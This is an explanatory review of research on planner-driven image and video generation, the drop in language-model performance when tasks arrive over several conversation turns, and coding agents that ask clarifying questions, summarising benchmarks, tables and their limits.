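Under the proposal, the user describes the desired feel, or "vibe", and a program called the Meta Planner designs the production. If the user asks for "a Hitchcockian suspenseful opening", the Meta Planner uses a knowledge base about film-making to turn "suspense" into constraints. These include a dolly zoom (the camera moves while the lens zooms the opposite way), high-contrast lighting, dissonant music, and editing that exploits what the audience or a character doesn't know.

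The planner then chooses models and tools, decides what each passes to the next, and sets technical details such as the number of sampling steps. A picture may need only one model, but a long video may need a team of agents to handle the script, characters, keyframes and post-production. Agents are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal with tools. If the user replies "make it darker", the planner changes the production plan instead of just running the model again.

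This is a position paper. Liu and colleagues ran no experiment of their own and point instead to earlier systems built for narrower jobs.

Turning "Hitchcockian" into a dolly zoom is a guess about the user's intent, like the details GPT-4 added to DALL-E 3 prompts. A user who imagined a long, still shot of a man at a window would get the wrong opening, even if it were well executed. But a planner could show the user its constraints before generating anything, which GPT-4's hidden rewriting didn't do.

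### How planned videos compare

One system the proposal cites, *AutoMV* (Tang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), makes a music video from a song. The two papers share two authors. Software first transcribes the lyrics and finds the verses and choruses. Google's Gemini then acts as screenwriter, dividing the song into segments and describing each character in a shared "character bank". A second model, Doubao, acts as director and writes the prompts for keyframes and clips. Gemini also checks the results, choosing from up to three candidates.

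Musicians, video directors and other industry professionals rated videos for 30 songs on 12 criteria.

| Video made by | Expert score (1 to 5) | Cost per song |
|---|---|---|
| Revid.ai | 1.06 | $10 |
| OpenArt | 1.45 | $20–40 |
| AutoMV | 2.42 | $10–20 |
| AutoMV without its checker | 2.08 | not given |
| AutoMV without the character bank | 1.84 | not given |
| AutoMV without lyrics | 1.81 | not given |
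| People | 2.90 | $10,000 or more |

Revid.ai and OpenArt are commercial tools that generate images and then animate them. Neither is really single-shot, so the comparison shows that one production process beat two others. Removing the lyrics or the character bank hurt AutoMV's results more than removing the checker did, so the results seem to depend more on planning than on checking.

AutoMV is also further behind human work than the total scores suggest. One criterion, worth a tenth of the total, rewards creative use of an AI look, and the human-made videos naturally scored only 1.05 on it. Without that criterion, the gap widens from 0.48 to 0.62 points.

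*VISTA* (Do, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a plan against a plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash expands a prompt into timed scenes, specifying the characters, camera, sounds and mood of each. Google's Veo 3 generates a batch of videos, and Gemini picks the best in a knockout tournament. Several critics, some told to look for faults, review the winner, and Gemini rewrites the prompt for the next round. The main experiment ran for five rounds.

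People preferred VISTA's videos to those of another self-revising system in 66.4% of comparisons. Three raters gave VISTA's videos an average of 3.77 out of 5 for visual quality and 3.47 for sound, while videos made directly from the user's prompt got 3.36 and 3.21. These small gains required a lot of computing. Each round used about 0.7 million tokens and generated about 28 videos, so the system made around 140 videos to deliver one.

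Most of VISTA's benefit came in the first round, before any critique. According to an automatic judge, the video VISTA selected in that round beat the directly generated video in 35.5% of single-scene cases and 37.8% of multi-scene ones, and many of the remaining cases were ties. Four rounds of critique and rewriting raised both figures to about 46%.

*DATAREEL* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for both methods. It compared prompting the model directly with running it as a multi-agent system on 150 short animated videos about data. An automatic judge preferred the multi-agent version in 138 pairs and agreed with each of two human judges about three-quarters of the time, so each human judge must have preferred the multi-agent version in roughly two-thirds of the pairs or more. The largest gains were in keeping to a consistent style.

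### Will better models make the plan unnecessary?

Liu and colleagues list four objections to their own proposal. One is that larger models may close the gap on their own. This objection rests on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

In *VideoGen-Agent*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with older and newer video models, which lets us compare the two kinds of progress. They trained this single agent to use tools such as web search, image search, a physics simulator and an object detector. They tested it on 600 prompts of six kinds that video models handle badly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results out of 100.

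| Kind of prompt | Seedance 1.0 alone | Agent with older models | Seedance 2.0 alone | Agent with newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with several objects | 74.6 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
| Specialised procedure | 55.5 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 92.1 |
| One named subject | 51.4 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Several named subjects | 44.2 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 86.7 |
| Falling or colliding objects | 46.2 | 67.9 | 60.2 | 69.2 |
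| Events in a set order | 66.8 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 94.6 |
| Average | 56.5 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 86.1 |

The objection is partly right. Upgrading the video model added 16.7 points, nearly as much as the 19.1 points the agent added to the old model. On scenes with several objects, the new model alone beat the agent with the old models.

But the agent added 12.9 points to the new model, and the upgrade hardly helped with events in a set order. One prompt of this kind describes a gutter heavy with rain, then a cracking bracket, then the gutter swinging down, each lasting four seconds. The agent generates the stages separately, starting each from the last frame of the previous one. Human raters preferred its videos to those of Seedance 2.0 alone in 84.3% of 400 judgments. The advantage would presumably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues chose prompts that target known weaknesses.

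VISTA's results also suggest that planning can help more when the underlying model is better. With the older Veo 2, VISTA's final videos beat directly generated ones in 23.8% of single-scene and 33.3% of multi-scene cases, compared with about 46% for Veo 3. Do and colleagues think Veo 2 was less able to use the added detail. This fits the DALL-E experiment, where longer prompts helped only the newer model.

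Planning may not be worth the effort for simple jobs. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 259 systems and benchmarks, concludes that direct generation can still be the right choice when failures are easy to spot and regenerate. This is often true of a single picture but rarely of a three-minute video.

### Directing without touching the picture

Another objection is that professionals often want "pixel-perfect" control, which words may not be able to provide. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system's interpretation of a vibe could override the creator's and make everyone's work look alike. If the knowledge base links Hitchcock with dolly zooms, anyone who mentions him is likely to get one.

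A plan can still give more control than a single generation does. AutoMV stores a description of each character's clothing in its character bank and copies it into the prompts, so correcting one entry should correct a wrong school uniform in every shot. Without the bank, the experts' rating for character consistency fell from 3.07 to 1.22. However, the bank stores descriptions in words, so a designer who wants the school badge two centimetres lower would probably still have to keep regenerating the shot until the badge appeared in the right place.

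These experiments can't show whether professionals would accept that. AutoMV's raters included video directors, but they only judged finished videos. Some newer systems involve the user even less. The "Director Agent" in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) plans, checks and assembles a film without a person approving each shot.

### No unit test for "cinematic"

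Code can fail to compile or fail a test, and a coding system can use those failures to improve. Liu and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a "cinematic atmosphere". The planner partly addresses this by replacing the mood with constraints that are easier to check. For example, a program may be able to detect a dolly zoom in a shot. But the constraints are only a proxy for suspense, so an opening could meet all of them and still be dull.

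Most systems therefore use a multimodal language model, which can process pictures or video, to judge the result. In the AutoMV study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same videos as the experts on the same criteria, and its ranking for artistic quality was the exact reverse of theirs.

| Video made by | Art score from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Art score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Revid.ai | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| OpenArt | 4.24 | 1.15 |
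| AutoMV | 3.61 | 2.12 |
| People | 3.20 | 2.17 |

Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the criterion about AI looks, because Gemini treated obvious AI effects as artistic novelty. When only Gemini's other two art criteria, visual quality and creativity, are averaged, the human videos score higher than OpenArt's, but OpenArt's still score higher than AutoMV's. A loop guided by Gemini's art scores would have moved away from what the experts liked.

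Automatic judges do better when the question is concrete. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of human raters on 92% of pairs overall and on every pair that tested the order of events, but on only 72% of those that tested specialised procedures, such as a particular tai chi movement.

Wang and colleagues warn that a learned judge may add little independent evidence if it shares the generator's preferences or blind spots. Several of these studies run this risk. VISTA used Gemini 2.5 Flash to plan, select and criticise the videos, and also as the main evaluator. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply part of the reward when training their agent, and later to score the benchmark. In both cases, the human comparisons are better evidence. More judges of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, and the survey recommends combining different kinds of evidence,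 such as source documents, automatic rules and human reviewers.

People also disagree about video quality. The two human judges in *DATAREEL* agreed on 81.3% of pairs, and VISTA's raters differed in how much they cared about sharp images or awkward movement. *DirectorBench* (2026) is designed to test whether judging a video for different kinds of viewers reveals differences that are lost in a single score. For intent, though, the relevant viewer is the person who asked for the video.

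### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

The remaining objection is that a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. In AutoMV, if the transcription software transcribes a lyric incorrectly, the error can carry over into later stages. The planner can also choose the wrong agents. *FRAMEWORKERS* (2026) tested how often a planner picked exactly the right sequence of agents for a video job. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 80.3% of cases on one test set and 47.5% on a harder one. A model trained for the task reached 91.0% and 81.5%, so a general-purpose language model may be a poor choice for the Meta Planner.

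Checks between steps can limit the damage. Suppose a production has $n$ steps, each goes wrong with probability $e$, and the system catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them end up right is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

A process with ten steps and a 5% error rate at each step has about a 60% chance of finishing without an error, or about 90% if checks catch four in five errors. The checks must be able to detect the errors, however. If the script contains a misheard lyric, a clip that matches the script will pass a check that only compares the two.

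Repair can also move the video away from the plan. *Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes documentary-style videos by editing existing footage. A critic agent reviews each scene and requests different footage if the clip is wrong. If no suitable footage exists, it has the planner rewrite the narration to fit what is available. The words and pictures then match, but the user may have wanted the scene that was dropped.

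A language model scored Auto-Director's videos at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for Seedance 2.0 and 4.62 for human editors. However, Seedance had to generate its footage, and it did worst on factual accuracy, where real footage is an obvious advantage.

A bad critic can do more harm than no critic. VISTA's win rate against direct prompting on one of the two test sets fell from 35.0% after the first round to 17.2% after the fifth when Do and colleagues removed its fault-finding critics and kept only the ordinary ones. Revision can also damage text, as it can pictures. Wang and colleagues cite a study of research reports in which later revisions made 16% to 27% of the previously covered content or citations worse.

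Such problems are harder to repair in video, because some faults appear only once the clips are put together. If a story doesn't make sense, the cause could be the script, a missing shot or the order of the clips. According to the survey, feedback that can't be traced to a particular part tends to trigger broad regeneration. The system then returns to re-rolling, which the planner was supposed to replace.

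## The same task given at once and in pieces

A user who gets a bad result from a chatbot can reply with whatever the first prompt left out instead of regenerating the response. But *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that supplying information over several turns works much worse than putting the same information in one prompt. Single-shot generation therefore isn't the whole problem.

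### Five ways to present one problem

One of the problems asks how long Jay will need to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages mention his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before it gets the message about melting will probably say three hours.

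Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions in this way. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software ("actions"), solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each main condition. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, usually simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The tested models were not told that more information would follow.

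Besides the whole and split versions, the researchers used three others to narrow down the cause. The table gives two models' scores on the four kinds of task that have right or wrong answers.

| How the model receives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole: the original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated: all the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split: at most one piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
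| Recap: split, then a last message repeating every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Repeated recap: every message repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The concatenated version tests whether the instructions lost information when the researchers broke them up. The 15 models averaged 95.1% of their whole-instruction scores on this version, which suggests that the instructions lost very little.

The recap version tests whether models fail because the information is scattered. Its last message contains everything in the concatenated prompt, so the model doesn't have to gather anything from earlier turns, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with that prompt. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which must have caused some of the drop.

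A chatbot can't use a final recap because it can't predict which message will be the user's last. Repeating everything so far in each message avoids this problem, but it recovered only 18% of the performance lost by GPT-4o and 31% of that lost by GPT-4o-mini.

On these four tasks, the model could try to answer after every message, and a split conversation ended as soon as it answered correctly, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the worse results either. In a smaller test, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to make models do worse. Translation was an exception, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the melting in Jay's problem changes the whole answer.

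### How far scores fell

The paper's introduction reports that average performance fell from 90% to 65%, while its abstract gives an average drop of 39%. The abstract's figure is a relative drop, but the two still don't match, because a fall of 25 percentage points from 90% is a relative drop of only 28%.

The 39% comes from the main results table. The researchers divided the split score by the whole score for each model and task, then averaged the results. In the same table, the average score on the four right-or-wrong tasks falls from about 84% to 49%, a relative drop of 41%. No average in the table matches the 90% and 65%, so 39% is the better figure to use.

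### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten attempts at each instruction let Laban and colleagues measure how much luck mattered. If $S$ is the list of ten scores, aptitude $A$ is its 90th percentile, roughly the score in a good run. Unreliability $U$ is the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

$$A = P_{90}(S) \qquad\qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from unreliability. The models could still solve most of the problems in a good run, but they had many more bad runs.

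A model's aptitude can stay the same while its users succeed much less often. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten attempts when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only three of ten when it gets the same instruction in pieces. The 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so aptitude hasn't changed, but the user's chance of success has fallen from 100% to 30%.

Lowering the temperature cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received whole instructions. It didn't help much in split conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can alter everything that follows. Unreliability there stayed at about 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0.

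### What goes wrong during the conversation

Laban and colleagues blame four behaviours, all of which could occur in Jay's problem. The model offers a *premature solution* of three hours, based on the *wrong assumption* that nothing melts. When the user mentions the melting, the model *relies on its earlier attempt* and patches it. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them and answer 4.2 hours, without accounting for the snowballs that melt during the extra time. *Long answers* make this worse because they add more of the model's own guesses to the conversation.

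On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first offered a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Solutions also grew longer as conversations went on. Even the correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from whole instructions, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. On five of the six tasks, conversations with shorter replies scored higher. The researchers proposed that wrong assumptions explain why early solutions and long replies do harm, but they did not measure these assumptions directly.

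These are correlations, and a conversation that is already going badly might also produce longer replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of earlier replies by experiment. In finished split conversations, they replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. Of 595 conversations that had failed, 303 now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed.

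The net gain was 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The effect depended on the task, with a large gain on actions and a loss on code. In a smaller comparison, replacing the replies with filler of the same length worked as well as deleting them, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation. Earlier replies can mislead a model, but they can also contain useful work, which is lost when all of them are deleted.

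### Misunderstanding the user

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues offered a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models are capable enough to carry out the request but misunderstand what the user means. In their view, answering early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and when details are missing, the model assumes what an average user would want.

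Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request. The assistant then answers that request instead of the conversation. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed split conversations with successful single prompts, using five problems from each kind of task. One rule is to collect the numbers and other details the user gave and to ignore the AI's replies.

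| Model | Whole | Split | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, so forgetting is probably not the main cause of the loss.

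However, these results fit both explanations. The mediator interprets the user's messages and also keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier replies, which should help if Laban and colleagues are right.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that the conversation lacks information about the user's intent. That is true of "Write a toast for Taylor", where nobody has mentioned the retirement, but not of the end of Jay's conversation, when every piece has arrived and the same pieces in a list would usually be enough. A plain list might score higher than the mediator, since GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 in the concatenated condition, although the two experiments differ in some details.

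Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives reason to doubt the claim about training. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had the full task, then answer as it would a single prompt. The model's score on split tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### When users change their minds

In the split experiment, users reveal more of their intent but never revise it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies "intent drift", in which an outdated part of a request still influences the result. In its benchmark, IntentFlux, a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, for example by asking for a program in one language and later choosing another. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

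On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score fell from 0.476 in conversations with few outdated requirements to 0.384 in those with many. Users changed their minds in both sets, so the drop doesn't measure the full effect of intent drift. A test of Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks included a single-prompt condition for comparison.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final request in a single prompt | 0.778 |
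| The conversation with changes | 0.367 |
| The conversation, plus a program's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation, plus the true final request | 0.549 |

Supplying the true final request recovered only 44% of the loss. The model no longer had to infer what the user wanted, but the old conversation was still in its context, as in the recap condition. If misunderstanding the user were the only problem, the score should have returned to about 0.778. This result is better evidence against Liu and colleagues' explanation than anything in the original split experiment.

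Length alone wasn't the cause. When the user gave the full request first and then only confirmed it for the same number of turns, the average score was 0.734. But this control removed both the gradual delivery and the changes, so it doesn't separate their effects.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks, adding different messages to the same split conversations. Splitting a task lowered the average score from 91.7% to 55.4%. The score fell to 51.0% when the user also asked two questions to clarify a requirement without changing it, and to 47.4% when the user suggested a change and then rejected it, although the final task was the same. For example, if a shopper asks for four bags, considers two and then decides to stay with four, the model may give the price of two.

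### Results on newer models

Four of the models that Chen and colleagues tested are more recent versions from large developers, though not those developers' strongest. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of the four solved when given the whole instruction at once, and then when given it in pieces.

| Model | Code | Maths | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
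| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

The problem has nearly disappeared for short programs but not for the other tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants, which people use through conversation, may explain the difference. Even on code, Gemini 3.7 Flash still fell from 99% to 68% when the user asked the two clarifying questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Chen and colleagues graded only the last reply, while Laban and colleagues stopped at the first correct answer.

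*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used a gentler test on newer models, in which a simulated user held back some details and supplied them in only two later messages. GPT-5.5's maths score fell only from 99% to 96%, but its score on difficult web-search questions fell from 65% to 46%. When the user also revised details and switched tasks, the maths score dropped to 80.5%. The user introduced late details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made them harder to miss.

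Tack and colleagues also tried restating the user's true current intent in every message. In one set of database conversations, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it got with a single prompt. The old conversation therefore seems to interfere with this newer model too.

The loss can also be much smaller. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on questions that required several facts and gave them retrieved documents to draw on. Revealing the question in pieces lowered their scores by 11.7% on average when the document search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one.

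### How far simulated users can be trusted

No real users took part in these experiments on split or changing requests. Laban and colleagues checked 200 conversations and found that the simulator's mistakes had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them. So the simulator followed its instructions, but those instructions may not describe how people behave.

Simulated users are in some ways easier to work with than people, because they eventually reveal everything, don't give up, and express themselves clearly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on real conversations to write as users do. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of coding and maths tasks when it talked to this model, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and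 found that the simulators were too cooperative, which inflated success rates.

In other respects, people may be easier than simulated users. Jay would probably object to an answer of three hours and explain what was wrong with it, whereas the simulated user just mentions the next fact. People also don't usually put every detail in a separate message. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service tasks with participants from four countries, found that simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

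Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably understates the problem in real conversations. They may be right, but the evidence doesn't settle it. It is more certain that scores drop when the task is given in pieces than how much they drop, because both conditions used the same tasks and graders.

### When a complete prompt is possible

For tasks like these, giving all the instructions in one prompt works better than giving them gradually, but only a user who knows all the requirements in advance can do that. The simulated users had them all because the researchers started with complete instructions and split them up. A person who doesn't yet know what they want may need the conversation to find out. The main experiments also don't show whether gradual instructions harm creative writing, such as a toast or a story, as much, because Laban and colleagues left it out.

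A user can still combine the two approaches. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation. This keeps what the user worked out along the way and leaves out the model's earlier attempts. The user should read the summary before pasting it, because it may include a requirement they rejected.

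## Coding agents that can ask before they act

A user who doesn't know which details matter can't put them all in the first prompt, but a model could ask for them before starting work. Asking matters more for coding agents, which often edit files and run commands for many steps without supervision. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking which kind the user meant at the second step could have prevented the wasted work.

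### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents notice missing information, ask good questions and use the answers. The study used 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check the fix. GPT-4o rewrote every issue as a vague summary, removing most of the code snippets and error messages. It also played the user, answering the agent's questions from the full issue and replying that it didn't have the information if the issue didn't contain it.

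To test whether agents notice missing details, the researchers randomly gave them either a full issue or a summary and told them they could ask questions. An agent that always asks, or never does, is right about whether to ask half the time.

| Model and instruction | Asked when nothing was missing | Didn't ask when details were missing | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 8% | 44% | 74% |
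| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told it may ask | 46% | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either instruction | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The test was easy because the summaries looked quite different from the full issues, so these results are poor. Stronger instructions made Claude Sonnet 4 more discriminating but made Llama ask about almost everything.

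The models also differed in how well they asked questions. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, but they got about the same amount of information. Claude searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any existing workarounds, and got little information.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how well agents used the answers by giving them the summaries and requiring them to ask questions. All six models fixed significantly more issues than when they had to guess. The largest relative gain was 74%, which would take a model from 20 fixes to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama reached only 54% of its own. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the simulated user could also name the files that needed changing,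 which agents with the full issue had to find.

### Building whole projects

Questions matter even more when an agent builds new software from a client's short request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software without further help. A task counted as successful only if the software passed every test.

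| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The scores without questions are probably low partly because the tests run the software in a particular way, which the agent often had to learn from the client. A real client might have accepted software that runs differently. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

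Asking the client questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between working from incomplete requirements and working from complete ones. Some of the remaining gap arose after the client had answered. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents, the agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. On another 6% to 8% of all requirements, an agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the test for it.

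This second kind of loss appears to be larger in *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to rebuild 480 open-source projects from vague requests and could ask up to 16 questions about each. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements but passed only 37% of the test cases. On a subset of 50 projects, the researchers attached all the available answers to the request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single, well-organised requirements document. In the split-instruction experiment, by contrast, a plain list of the pieces worked nearly as well as the original prompt. Those tasks were much shorter, so scattered requirements may be harder to use in a large project.

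### Which questions help

Current models can ask clarifying questions efficiently on short programming problems. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) created separate versions of 750 problems by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT5-Coder asked about 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. It took 1.5 turns on average to obtain a condition, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

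Agents seem to choose their questions less well in more realistic work. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding models that decide for themselves whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, which asks when sampled programs produce different outputs, asks many unnecessary ones.

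Training can improve the choice of questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions and leaves the coding to another model. Rewarding it for each bug fixed was impractical because every question would have required a full repair attempt. Instead, a language model scored its questions on four criteria: whether the report already answered them, whether they were specific to the report, whether the user could answer them, and whether they sought the kinds of information most closely linked to successful repairs, among which error messages ranked highest.

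| Questions written by | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (full issue supplied) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues out of 250, which is effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. For a bug report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked for the intermediate typesetting file and whether the spaces in it were explicit, which someone reporting a bug is unlikely to know.

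When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. That conclusion seems too strong. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of the issues with the same 34% share, so something else about the questions must have changed too.

### When in a task to ask

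Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing by supplying missing information at fixed points in a task instead of waiting for the agent to ask. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to deliver, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

| Kind of task and missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
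|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool-use tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Their explanation is that an answer can't help with work the agent has already committed to. If $C(t)$ is the share of actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing detail, the value of the answer is at most

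$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

The goal affects nearly every action, so $C(t)$ rises quickly. The choice of data affects fewer of them.

In code repair, learning the goal after 90% of the task still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite a patch quickly. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The figures are rough because each of the four rows is based on only about 20 to 30 combinations of task and model, but early answers did best in every row.

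Left to themselves, agents asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked halfway through. Human freelancers seem to learn what they need sooner. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

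### How often deployed agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues note that their rate of stops is much lower than Anthropic's. Their volunteers may not be typical users, and the two studies may count stops differently. In Anthropic's sample, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between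 approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

Many turns are clear instructions, such as saving the current changes, so a rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low. Some objections also concern ordinary bugs, which a question would not have prevented. But if even one objection in ten comes from a wrong guess about what the user wanted, agents guess wrong more often than they ask.

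### Why models answer instead of asking

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models learn to answer immediately because of how companies collect the human preferences used to train them. Raters usually see a conversation and choose between possible next replies. A complete answer looks useful at once, even if it assumes the wrong meaning of "football", but the value of a clarifying question becomes clear only after the user replies.

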